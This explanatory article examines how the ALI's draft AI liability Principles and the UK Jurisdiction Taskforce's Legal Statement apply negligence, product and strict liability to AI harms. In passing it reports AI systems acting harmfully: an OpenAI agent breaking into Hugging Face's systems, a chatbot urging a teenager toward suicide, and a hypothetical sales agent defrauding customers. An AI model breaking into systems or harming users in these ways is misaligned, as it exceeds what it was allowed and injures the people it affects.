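# How expert statements of existing law shape AI liability before courts rule

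## What expert statements of law are and why AI has attracted them

An expert statement of law is a text in which a private or semi-official body sets out what existing law is, or how it applies to something new. No court has to follow it. Two bodies have worked on such statements about civil liability for AI, which concerns who pays compensation when an AI system causes harm. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private US body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, began its project in October 2024 and is still drafting. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by a senior English judge, published its text in July 2026.

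Suppose an AI system steers a delivery robot into a pedestrian, breaking her hip. The robot's maker bought its vision software from one firm and a general-purpose model from another, and a supermarket was operating the robot. No appellate court in that state has ruled on a claim like hers, but the maker's lawyer still has to advise on whether to settle, what to change in the next version and how much insurance to buy. Lawyers in England are in a similar position. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the taskforce, described AI liability at the July launch as "an area where few cases have reached the courts", the Law Gazette reported. The taskforce's drafters had found no sign that an English court had applied the law of negligence to an AI failure.

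### Binding and persuasive law

Most of the law on accidental injury in the United States and England is common law, which judges develop as they decide cases. The rule on which a decision rests becomes a precedent that lower courts in the same system must follow. A trial judge in Ohio, for example, must follow the Ohio Supreme Court on Ohio negligence law. The judge may find a Texas decision or a professor's treatise convincing, but does not have to follow it. Lawyers call such sources persuasive authority. A legislature can replace a judge-made rule by passing a statute.

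When no precedent fits, a judge reasons by analogy from the nearest one. For the robot, that might be a case about a car with bad brakes or one about a careless employee, and the two point to different defendants. Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor, leads the ALI's AI project. He sees parallels in litigation over medicines, toxic substances and medical malpractice, where proof of cause is also a matter of probability, according to *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary of an interview with him. The robot maker's lawyer has to guess which analogy the court will accept. An expert statement offers a group's considered answer to the same problem, with reasons.

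However eminent the group, its text is only persuasive authority. In its handbook for drafters, *Capturing the Voice of The American Law Institute*, the American Law Institute (ALI, 2015) treats it as obvious that every rule in its best-known texts must give way to a contrary statute, a controlling precedent or an applicable regulation. Vos conceded as much about the taskforce's 2019 text on cryptoassets in his foreword to it, as Trowers & Hamlins report in *UKJT issues legal statement on the status of cryptoassets and smart contracts*. A section of such a text becomes binding only when a court adopts it, which means expressly deciding that the section is the law of its jurisdiction. Lower courts there must then follow the section because of the court's decision, not because of the ALI. Citing a text is not enough to adopt it, since a judge can cite it in passing or in order to reject it.

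### What the texts look like

Gold and Gordon (2023), in *The American Law Institute*, a centennial history, date the ALI's founding to a meeting in Washington on 23 February 1923. The founders thought American law had become uncertain and complex, with too many decisions from too many courts. They wanted academics to set out the rules in an orderly way, with judges and practitioners overseeing the work. From the start they wanted to improve the law as well as tidy it, and the ALI's certificate of incorporation refers to "clarification and simplification of the law and its better adaptation to social needs". Gold and Gordon remark that the founding aims were not always consistent. The founders hoped the ALI would help the law keep up with social change, but advised it to avoid fields divided by social, economic or political controversy. AI liability would probably have been one of those fields.

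The main product of the American Law Institute (ALI) is the Restatement, a text for courts that sets out judge-made law as numbered rules. Under the ALI's handbook, the drafter first finds out what most states do and then looks for trends. If 30 states have adopted one rule, but the 20 that considered the point most recently adopted another, the drafter takes that into account. The drafter then asks which rule fits best with the rest of the law and, finally, which rule works better. The handbook gives no formula for weighing these four considerations. The drafter may therefore choose a minority rule, but must do so explicitly and give the reasons.

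Section 48 of the second Restatement of Contracts shows the form. It covers offers whose maker or recipient dies or loses legal capacity before the recipient accepts. The rule, printed in bold and called the black letter, states that the power to accept "is terminated". The drafters chose this wording to sound like a judge announcing the law. According to the handbook, "shall be terminated" would sound like a statute and "should be terminated" like a proposal for reform. A comment follows, explaining the reason for the rule and its limits. It includes illustrations that apply the rule to small invented cases. One for section 48 might run: A offers to sell B a horse and dies that night; B, unaware, posts an acceptance the next morning; there is no contract. The reporter's notes come last and list the decisions, statutes and scholarship for and against the rule. "Reporter" is the ALI's word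 for the academic who drafts the text.

These parts do not have equal standing. According to the American Law Institute's one-page guide *What is inside a Restatement?* (2025), the black letter and the comments, including their illustrations, count as the ALI's position, while the notes remain the reporter's own work. Members and Council see the notes but do not approve them. The ALI therefore takes no responsibility for the notes, which are the part of the text that lets a reader check a rule against the cases.

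A Principles project looks much like a Restatement but has a different purpose. The ALI writes Principles mainly for legislatures, agencies and private organisations, in fields where there is too little law to restate or where it wants to recommend change. Its Principles on family dissolution, for example, provide that after a long marriage part of each spouse's separate property "should be recharacterized" as shared, and leave the formula to each state. The form grew out of a project on corporate governance that began with "Restatement" in its title and later dropped the word. Because Principles mix existing law with proposals, the handbook requires the comments to make clear how far each black-letter principle matches actual law. That explanation is probably the most useful part of any section for a reader who wants to know how a court would rule now.

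The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's equivalent is the Legal Statement, a text on how English private law applies to a new technology. The taskforce published statements on cryptoassets and digital securities before turning to AI. According to *AI and Legal Liability*, a note on the consultation draft by the law firm Wiggin, the taskforce describes its role as explaining how existing common law is likely to deal with new questions, not proposing reforms. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the launch audience that the team had "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be". Drafters can more easily keep such opinions out when there are decisions to report. Their main point about negligence is that there is "no conceptual reason" why its principles cannot cover AI failures. This may well be right, but it is a prediction about what judges will find sensible,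 and a drafter's own view of what is sensible is bound to affect it.

### From first draft to vote

The two bodies started within about two months of each other but have moved at very different speeds. The taskforce set up its AI subcommittee in December 2024. Six lawyers drafted the Legal Statement and consulted eight other experts, according to *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*, a notice from 5RB, one drafter's chambers. The taskforce took public comments in January and February 2026 and published the final text that July.

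The ALI's process is slower because more people can stop a draft. The ALI's governing Council, or the Council's executive committee, must first approve the project and the choice of reporter. The reporter then writes a Preliminary Draft of part of the work, which the advisers read closely. The ALI's director picks these practitioners, judges and scholars for their knowledge of the field or their particular perspective. The advisers listed on the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page include state supreme court judges, torts professors and lawyers at AI companies. The Members Consultative Group, which any interested ALI member can join, reads the same draft. Neither group can order changes. The advisers may take a straw vote, and the reporter may go against it but must tell the Council about any serious disagreement.

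The Council debates a revised version, the Council Draft, takes binding votes and decides what may go forward. The reporter then prepares a Tentative Draft for the whole membership, which meets each May. Members can move amendments from the floor, and they approve the draft or send it back, in whole or in part. If their position differs from the Council's, the Council must reconsider the point. According to the American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle*, a draft becomes the ALI's current position once both bodies have approved it, and lawyers may cite it in court from then on, often years before the bound volume appears.

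The AI project is unfinished. The American Law Institute scheduled an online meeting of the advisers and the members' group on an AI draft for 26 June 2026. Such meetings review Preliminary Drafts, which only participants and the Council may see. Even so, Ballard Spahr reported in May that preliminary drafts were already beginning to shape legal and academic discussion, so the project evidently has some influence before any vote.

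### The liability rules at stake

The doctrines that both groups are applying to AI are old, and three terms cover most of the ground.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Under English law, as Whittaker summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of the required standard, and that this caused foreseeable harm. For example, a pedestrian injured by a robot might prove that its maker planned to sell it in rainy cities but never tested it on wet ground.

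Products liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm that a defective product causes. Here the pedestrian would argue that the robot itself was defective, rather than that the testing programme was inadequate. For example, the software in every unit might fail to recognise people who are bending down. In many places it is unsettled whether software on its own counts as a product. Whittaker, a solicitor in the taskforce's expert group, reports that Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI inside a physical machine but probably not an AI system that is purely software. On that reading, the pedestrian could rely on the Act, but someone injured by the same model through a phone app could not.

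Strict liability applies without proof of carelessness. If one robot leaves the factory with a corrupted copy of its software, the maker is liable for the harm that results, however carefully it inspected the robot. Strict liability overlaps with products liability, but they are not the same. American courts have generally held makers strictly liable for a faulty unit of that kind, but many judge a flawed design by something close to the negligence test.

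Which liability standard applies matters a good deal for AI. If nobody can reconstruct why a robot turned left, an injured pedestrian may never be able to prove carelessness or a defect. Many tort scholars conclude that businesses selling AI should therefore be strictly liable, according to an article abstract on the *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page of The ALI Adviser, the ALI's project blog. The abstract disputes that conclusion, arguing that wider liability would make it substantially more expensive to compensate injuries through insurance. This is a disagreement about policy, and hardly any AI cases exist that could settle it.

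### Why the ALI chose Principles

The American Law Institute (ALI) chose to draft principles rather than a restatement because of that shortage of cases. In *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Geistfeld explained that courts were already seeing AI claims, but largely about copyright and privacy, and that there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw that could be usefully restated". Legislatures and regulators were already acting, and Geistfeld thought they could use a set of principles rooted in the common law. The robot has nearly all the features of AI that he said would strain existing doctrine, among them the lack of a single purpose, opaque decisions, long supply chains, open-source code and growing autonomy.

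The American Law Institute's (ALI's) choice of Principles for its AI project is unusual. Under the ALI's rules, Principles may address courts only when an area is so new that it has little established law. In their foreword to Gold and Gordon's history, David Levi and Richard Revesz, then the ALI's president and director, wrote that it had undertaken no such project in the previous decade. The AI project, which aims to help courts as well as regulators and technologists, therefore has few recent models. The ALI has also not fully settled what voice such a text should use. Its *Toward Clearer Guidance*, a piece on drafting Principles, rules out both the declarative voice of a common-law judge and the prescriptive voice of a legislature.

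Geistfeld, as quoted by Ballard Spahr, describes the aim as working out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". If the adaptation is small, the result is close to a description of the law, and a judge can rely on it as one. A large adaptation is a proposal, and the ALI accepts in its handbook that an unelected body has "no special authority to make major innovations in matters of public policy". The shortage of cases makes a text on AI attractive, but it also makes it hard for readers to tell a description from a proposal, because they can't check the text in the usual way, by reading the decisions in its notes.

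### Standards, ethics codes and statutes

Companies that build AI already face technical standards, which give engineers a way to build, test or document a system, and ethics codes, which set out the conduct that a profession or company expects of its people. Lawyers group both with expert statements as soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct or decisions without legal force. Standards and codes contain recommendations, which a company can often decline. By contrast, experts who write a statement of existing law claim to describe rules that a court would apply anyway, so if they are right, the robot's maker is liable whether or not it has heard of those rules. The ALI marks this boundary by printing advice on good practice, which carries no liability for those who ignore it, in ordinary type, or "gray letter".

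Statutes are binding, but a statute on AI may not cover compensation. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's point that the European Union's AI Act contains extensive regulatory measures but does not address private-law liability. A company can comply fully with such an Act and still not know whether it owes an injured pedestrian anything.

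How much weight the maker's lawyer should give an expert statement depends largely on questions of fact. These include whether judges follow such texts when not obliged to, whether they adopt the rules or merely cite them, and how long an adopted rule lasts before courts or legislatures abandon it. It also matters how accurately earlier drafters reported the decisions they relied on, and who writes the texts, since some participants work for companies that would pay under one rule and not under another.

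## What the American Law Institute is drafting on AI liability

The ALI's AI project covers physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage. According to The ALI Adviser, copyright infringement, defamation and privacy raise separate legal questions and belong to other ALI projects. The AI project would therefore cover a delivery robot breaking a pedestrian's hip, but not a chatbot falsely calling someone a fraudster. The ALI may widen the scope later. Mark Geistfeld is drafting the project with Ketan Ramakrishnan, an associate professor at Yale Law School.

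By late 2026 the text was still at the first drafting stage. ALI members voted on drafts from seven projects at their May meeting, but the AI project was not among them, according to the *ALI Reporter* (2026). After the online meeting of 26 June, the ALI scheduled another for 30 October in Philadelphia, where the advisers and the members' group were to discuss a new Preliminary Draft. The Council's autumn session fell two weeks earlier, according to the ALI's *Council Meeting* notice. In early December, the ALI's project page still listed only one Council decision, the one that started the work in October 2024.

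Outsiders cannot read the drafts and know their content only from the May 2026 interview with Geistfeld, which Ballard Spahr published as a transcript, and from articles that he and the other reporter have written in their own names. The reporters do not speak for the ALI in these articles, and they may since have changed some of what Geistfeld described in May.

### From general tort law to a duty of care

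The draft opens with the principle that the common law of torts, the body of law on civil wrongs such as negligence, applies to AI models and systems. Stating this seemingly obvious principle makes clear that AI companies are already subject to tort liability. Geistfeld recalls a concern that they were assuming any legal framework would have to come from Washington. The draft then sets out a duty of reasonable care for anyone who "distributes, provides, or releases" a model or system. These verbs seem to cover a developer who gives a model away as well as one who sells it. The reporters have left the liability of users, such as a supermarket that operates a robot carelessly, for a second round.

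There are few AI cases to cite, so the reporters derive these rules from the third Restatement of Torts, which restates American tort law in general. Geistfeld said the draft looks like a Restatement until the reader reaches the notes, "and then you realize that we're actually just reasoning our way to these ...". He does not think the ALI could invent better rules instead, because its members would probably vote them down. Judges would also have no reason to defer to such rules, since the ALI's expertise lies in drawing conclusions from existing legal materials.

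Much of that reasoning is by analogy. A model's architecture involves trade-offs between usefulness and risk, as a car's frame does, and courts have long judged car frames. A company that can see its model being misused resembles a person who can see danger developing and is able to intervene. Neither has to foresee the exact accident. A developer cannot predict every answer a chatbot will give, but can predict that somebody will ask it how to build a bioweapon, and should therefore install a filter. Geistfeld accepts that some behaviour will be unforeseeable even in general terms. Victims in those cases receive no compensation under ordinary negligence law.

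### Product or service

Geistfeld expects everyone who sues over a physical injury from AI to plead both negligence and products liability. The court must then decide whether the system is a product or a service, since only negligence applies to a service. The ALI left that question open for software in the 1990s. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) that no state court has clearly resolved it since.

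For decades courts did not need to define "product", because products were tangible and services were not. New York's highest court reached the question only a few years ago, according to Geistfeld. He argues that tangibility mattered because the maker of a physical thing builds its safety decisions into the thing. A court can test a ladder and find it dangerous without learning how anyone at the factory behaved. With surgery, the court judges the surgeon's conduct because the operation cannot be tested apart from the surgeon. On this reasoning a trained model looks rather like a ladder, since an expert can run it and measure how it performs. The comparison is weaker when the provider keeps altering the model after release.

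The harder problem is that AI models produce information. A false statement is sometimes a defect in information, but Geistfeld doubts that truth is usually the right test of its design. Early decisions on social media treated the platform as a service when the complaint was about content and as a product when it was about the method of delivery. Bexis (2025), on the Drug and Device Law blog, describes a similar division in a chatbot case, where the claim over weak age checks survived and the claims over what the chatbot wrote did not. Geistfeld objects that everything an AI model puts out is information, so if all information is a service, no model can ever be a product.

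The reporters therefore need a theory of which information counts as a product, and no existing body of decisions contains one. Their advisers received the first attempt "lukewarmly", and the reporters rewrote it. Geistfeld said in May that he was fairly comfortable with the new version, though he did not say which information it counts as a product.

*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026), from July, describes a further difficulty with classifying AI as a product. Under the third Restatement, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and the maker is strictly liable for it. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when its sensors register certain physical triggers, so an airbag that does this has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is still hurt. AI developers, by contrast, usually write safety measures as goals, such as "do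 not crash". Every crash departs from that goal and would therefore count as a malfunction, even in a car that crashes far less often than human drivers do. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He would instead ask whether the system performed more dangerously than adequately warned consumers would expect.

That test works well enough for the person who bought the car, but it is less clear how it helps a pedestrian in the car's path, who neither bought the car nor read a warning. The article is also awkward for the project, because in May Geistfeld described the third Restatement as the source of the AI principles, and in July he argued that one of the Restatement's central definitions fails for AI.

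### A missed cancer and three possible defendants

Geistfeld thinks AI is organised in layers that all run on one base, unlike car making, where a manufacturer buys brakes from a supplier and sells the finished car through a dealer. The base is a foundation model, a general-purpose model that one laboratory trains and other firms build on. Those firms may add safeguards or fine-tune the model (train it further on specialised data). Firms at each layer have different opportunities to prevent harm, and the reporters want to place each duty on whoever can carry it out.

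Suppose a laboratory trains a foundation model, a medical software company fine-tunes it to find skin cancer in photographs, and a hospital uses the tool. The tool classifies a mole on a Black woman's foot as harmless. Eight months later a doctor finds that the mole is melanoma, and the woman dies. Her family learns that the company fine-tuned the tool almost entirely on photographs of white men.

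The family's best option is to sue the company, which chose the photographs. Geistfeld uses almost the same facts as his example of an easily foreseeable failure. The laboratory is responsible for the data in the base model, which nobody higher up the stack could change, but it did not choose the photographs. Monitoring is a separate duty. If the laboratory only built the model and handed it over, it cannot see that the tool keeps missing cancers in Black patients, but the company and the hospital may be able to. The hospital is probably a user, in which case the first round of drafting will cover it only briefly. The family could still sue the hospital under ordinary medical negligence law.

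It is sensible to base a developer's duties on its control over a model, but this could reward developers for giving up control. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can no longer monitor or correct the model. If the duty to monitor ended at that point, publishing would be an easy way to avoid liability. The draft imposes a duty of care on anyone who "releases" a model, which could prevent this if courts hold that the decision to publish itself requires care.

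### The black box and proof of cause

Geistfeld thinks scholars overstate the difficulty of proving negligence when nobody can see why a model did what it did. His example is an AI agent that replaces a human employee in dealing with people online in financial services. Those people need to be able to predict the agent's conduct, so a court might hold it to the standard of a reasonable person. The court would then compare what the agent did with what a careful human would have done. It would not need to look inside the model, just as it does not need to look inside a human defendant's head. Geistfeld offered this as a first approximation, for systems whose purpose is to save labour. Where the inner workings do matter, he suspects courts will need "targeted rules of strict liability".

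A claimant who proves carelessness must also prove that it caused her injury, which in American courts ordinarily means showing that it more likely than not did so. Some invented figures for the skin-cancer tool show how a strong case can fail this test. Suppose the tool misses 30 of every 100 melanomas in Black patients, and a properly trained one would have missed 10. The poor training then accounts for 20 of the 30 misses, or two-thirds. Suppose also that 60 of every 100 patients survive with prompt treatment and 40 with late treatment. Of the 60 who die after late treatment, 40 would have died anyway, so the delay accounts for a third of the deaths. If the two fractions are independent, the chance that poor training caused this woman's death is two-thirds of one-third, or about 22 per cent. Because that is less than 50 per cent, her family loses, as does every other family in the same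 position, although the company's carelessness certainly killed some of these patients.

As of May, Geistfeld had not yet worked through causation, which he expects to be among the most contentious parts of the project. He argues that if no victim can ever prove cause, the company effectively owes no duty, and that a right without a remedy is a problem under several state constitutions. But he is also unwilling to excuse claimants from proving cause merely because it is hard. He approaches the problem through analogies with medicines, toxic substances and medical malpractice. For instance, a delay in chemotherapy may lower a patient's chance of survival by 30 per cent, but if she dies, nobody can tell whether the delay caused her death.

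The reporters can draw on these analogies, since some states already let patients recover damages for a lost chance of survival. But Geistfeld concedes that those cases have been difficult in tort law too. AI cases may be easier in one respect, because experts can run the same tool again on thousands of photographs but can't rerun a patient's illness.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's article is a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models. He starts by claiming that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. It is also the broadest kind. Products liability usually depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so it may not cover harm caused by a model that a laboratory runs only internally, or by one whose weights thieves have stolen. Negligence can cover both cases because it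 rests on a general duty to take reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan would nevertheless have courts extend negligence law in two ways. One concerns proof. He thinks that if a chatbot urged a teenager to kill himself, the family could probably find evidence of carelessness in the developer's files, but the search would be expensive and the uncertainty would lower any settlement. He proposes a malfunction doctrine that would let a jury find the developer careless from a model's clearly flawed behaviour alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. Courts already allow similar inferences in some negligence and products cases.

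This would do little for the family in the skin-cancer case, because even good tools miss some cancers and a single miss is not clearly a malfunction. But it would help a patient who received instructions from the same tool to take fifty times the normal dose of a drug.

The other extension concerns which kinds of harm negligence law covers. The law protects people against purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole". He would require developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a tort or a crime if a person did it. Some scholars would instead hold the developer liable for the agent's conduct, as an employer is for an employee's, but he sees serious conceptual difficulties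 in attributing torts to a model.

The proposed duty would mostly matter for harms that the ALI project excludes, at least for now. Ramakrishnan also presents both extensions as proposals, writing that courts "should" adopt them.

### The argument over strict liability

The best argument for strict liability starts from the harm that remains even when everyone is careful. People who blast with dynamite pay for the damage they cause even if they did everything right, because blasting is dangerous however well it is done. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) contends that advanced AI likewise creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Under negligence, a careful developer keeps the profits from such a system while strangers bear the remaining losses. Strict liability makes the developer pay for those losses, which gives it a reason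 to consider whether to release the system at all, as well as how carefully to do so. It also spares victims from having to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system.

Porcaro's main example is an OpenAI agent that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. The delay suggests poor monitoring, so a negligence claim might have succeeded too. A break-in that good monitoring failed to prevent would be a better test, because a negligence claim would probably fail.

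Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, goes further and pairs strict liability with punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss.

The pairing makes sense for disasters because a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the prospect of ordinary damages gives it too little reason to avoid a loss many times larger than its assets. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

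Porcaro believes that American tort law already has a suitable framework for advanced AI, while Weil believes that the law has to change. The ALI could include strict liability for advanced AI in a text on existing law if Porcaro is right, but only as a proposal if Weil is. Existing doctrine gives Porcaro some support, but courts usually apply the strict liability rule for dynamite only to activities that are not in common use. Training the largest models meets that condition, unlike using a chatbot.

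Ramakrishnan's main reply is that developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. A model that finds security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and much of the gain goes to people who never pay the developer. If the developer must pay for every misuse but earns only part of the benefit, it may withhold a tool that does more good than harm. He adds that the threat of liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, because the findings could be used against them in court. He considers this a general weakness of tort law and concludes that governments urgently need to regulate AI before harm occurs.

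In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld replies that the usual theory, which counts on businesses' liability insurance to compensate victims efficiently, leaves out the extra cost of compensating them that way. The cost is higher partly because a liability insurer pays only after a claim, often with lawyers and experts on both sides, while a patient's health insurer pays her hospital bill without asking who was at fault. Strict liability would simplify each claim but also bring more claims. Geistfeld's argument is weakest for people with no health or disability insurance, who may have no other source of compensation.

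Neither reply rules out strict liability for particular activities, and Geistfeld expects some. Across-the-board strict liability, which *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also rejects, is harder to defend. It would make the maker of the skin-cancer tool responsible for every cancer the tool missed, including those any doctor would have missed. The family would no longer have to show that better training would have caught the melanoma, but to prove causation they would still have to show that the delay killed her, and on the figures above the chance of that is only one in three.

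### A decade to finish, with earlier citations

Geistfeld expects the whole project to take "easily a decade", so the bound volume would appear in about 2034. He also expects courts to cite drafts well before then, and says the reporters are choosing the order of their work with this in mind.

Hawaii's Supreme Court has already adopted the approach to punitive damages in the American Law Institute's Restatement on tort remedies, the institute reports, although the official volume has yet to appear. The ALI began that Restatement in 2019, and members approved the last sections in May 2026. The court could check the draft against many older decisions. In the AI project, judges will probably see the sections on reasonable care and products first, because the reporters started there. The sections on causation, where claimants may need the most help, could come years later.

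## What the English legal statement says about harm caused by AI

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It covers unintentional harm under English private law, which governs claims between individuals and companies. It includes financial loss and damage to reputation as well as physical injury, so its scope is wider than the ALI's. Whittaker notes that it leaves out data protection, intellectual property and competition law, among other fields.

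The legal statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, this means that the link between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control over the output. A tool that only labels photographs would qualify, although in everyday speech an autonomous machine is one that acts alone. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the definition as "deceptively simple and all-encompassing". Its breadth probably does little harm, because the drafters are applying rules that cover everyone anyway, whereas in a statute the definition would decide who is liable.

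The English legal statement's main conclusion is that existing law can deal with most AI harm without a special liability regime. According to the statement, contracts are likely to settle most disputes between businesses in the supply chain. For example, a hospital can negotiate with the developer of a diagnostic tool over who pays if the tool fails. The patient has no contract with the developer, so she would usually have to rely on negligence, which takes up much of the statement. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* gives the statement's length as 130 pages.

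The taskforce calls the Legal Statement "authoritative" on its website. But the drafters warn readers, in a passage that Mills & Reeve quote, not to rely on anything in it for their own case.

### Who can be sued

An AI system is not a legal person in English law, so nobody can sue it. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another commits, as when an employer pays for an employee's carelessness. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that nobody, including its owner, can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it cannot commit a legal wrong. An employer is still liable when an employee uses AI carelessly, for example when an accountant copies a chatbot's figures into a client's tax return without checking them.

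Some organisations also owe a non-delegable duty, which they cannot escape by giving the work to somebody else. Employers owe such a duty to their staff, and hospitals to their patients. In the statement's example, an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the Trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step to keep her safe. It could then try to recover some of the money from the developer. The patient is much better off suing her local hospital than a software company that may be abroad.

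The outcome is less clear if the developer was careful too. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that in the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the Supreme Court made the body that outsources the work liable for its contractor's negligence. But a tool can miss a tumour without anyone having been negligent, and on a strict reading of *Woodland*, the patient would then recover nothing.

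### Careless use and careless failure to use

A radiologist owes patients the same duty of care with or without AI. The standard the radiologist must meet depends on what competent radiologists do, which will change as the tools improve. The drafters think a professional is likely to be negligent if nobody checks an AI system's output, or if a client's confidential information goes into a system that does not protect it. Using a new system from an untested provider without investigating it first would probably also be negligent.

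The draft statement's most widely reported conclusion is that a professional could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. Its example is a radiologist who misses a cancer that an extremely effective AI system would have found. In its response to the draft, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers said this example may be "overly simplistic". The association argued that failing to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent, and that a tool becomes part of the required standard once large studies have shown its benefit and clinical guidelines and the medical royal colleges recommend it.

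The drafters and the association agree that the test is what a competent professional would have done, but they differ over how soon a radiologist could fail it. The association better explains how medical standards change, and by its account few doctors need to worry yet. The drafters still kept the radiologist example in the final text.

### Proving what the AI caused

In English law, a claimant must normally show that she would not have been harmed "but for" the defendant's carelessness. The legal statement says courts can usually apply this test to AI. The test is difficult to apply when nobody can work out what the system would have done if its developer had trained it properly.

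The legal statement offers several ways to address the difficulty of proving causation. If a company failed to keep records that would have settled the point, the court can draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Experts can run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. Courts have also relaxed the test for causation. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not show which employer's asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. According to A&O Shearman, no court has yet applied this approach outside personal injury.

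Another relaxation, new in the final text, is "material contribution to damage". The drafters imagine two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Each negligently discharges the same amount into a river, and together they push pollution above a threshold. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin retell the example, the ordinary test might be enough, since pollution would have stayed below the threshold if either plant had discharged nothing. The need for the principle is clearer with three plants. If the threshold is 100 tonnes and each plant discharges 60, any one operator can truthfully say that the other two would have crossed the threshold anyway, so nobody would be liable on the ordinary test. The drafters see "no reason in principle" why courts could not apply material contribution to AI, and the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it as a general principle, according to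 Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

Neither relaxation would clearly help the family of the woman whose melanoma an AI tool missed. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had cut a cancer patient's chance of a cure from 42 to 25 per cent. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the patient probably would not have been cured even without the delay.

Unexpected behaviour by the AI system itself raises a separate problem. A later event can break the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm, as a criminal's independent decision often does. The personal injury lawyers feared that a court might treat behaviour a system had learned for itself as such an event, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. The drafters consider it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for a system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.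 Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that the more a system can do on its own, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

However, according to A&O Shearman, the drafters also acknowledge that courts may find it difficult to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable without developing tort law further. This is probably because of the exception for unforeseeable acts, since a more autonomous system has more ways to do something nobody expected. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the taskforce has also left open how contracts and tort law fit together when several AI agents jointly cause harm.

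### Developers of general-purpose models

The drafters think that the developer of a narrow tool, such as one for reading medical scans, is much more exposed to liability than the laboratory that trained the underlying model. They would generally not expect the laboratory to be liable for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses", in Whittaker's summary. For unforeseeable uses, this mostly restates existing law, because negligence does not make anyone liable for unforeseeable harm. Insufficiently tested uses are more debatable, because a laboratory may know that people ask its model about drug doses and still not have tested the answers. The drafters' main argument is that a general-purpose model has so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that any particular one was foreseeable.

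This leaves the firm that builds a product on the model in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". Its customers can sue it, but it may not be able to make the laboratory share the cost. Fixing faults may also increase the firm's exposure, because the drafters suggest that a developer who sends out updates to deal with risks is more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman sees an obvious risk that this will discourage updates, but doubts that many developers would withhold them. A developer who left a known fault alone would be more likely to face a claim and would find it harder to show that it had taken care.

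For deliberate misuse, the drafters compare AI developers with knife manufacturers, who know that some buyers will commit crimes but are not generally liable for them. They would make an exception where the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or where the developer could and should have stopped the misuse. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also monitor users and cut them off, which a knife manufacturer cannot do after a sale. The exception for preventable misuse could therefore matter more for AI than the comparison suggests.

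### A wrong answer from a chatbot

Suppose a self-employed plumber visits a heat-pump maker's website and asks its chatbot whether a certain pump will work with the narrow pipes in a customer's house. The chatbot, which answers in the maker's name, says it will. She buys the pump from a wholesaler and has no contract with the maker. She installs the pump, but it cannot heat the house. Because she promised the customer a fixed price, she has to spend £9,000 of her own money on new pipes.

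The plumber's lawyer would first ask whose statement the chatbot's answer was. The legal statement says a court is likely to treat a chatbot's answers as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. It says the developer of the chatbot, or of the underlying model, is unlikely to have made any statement to her. She should therefore sue the heat-pump maker. She would also have to show that the maker had assumed responsibility for the answer and that she reasonably relied on it. This should not be hard if the website invites installers to ask technical questions.

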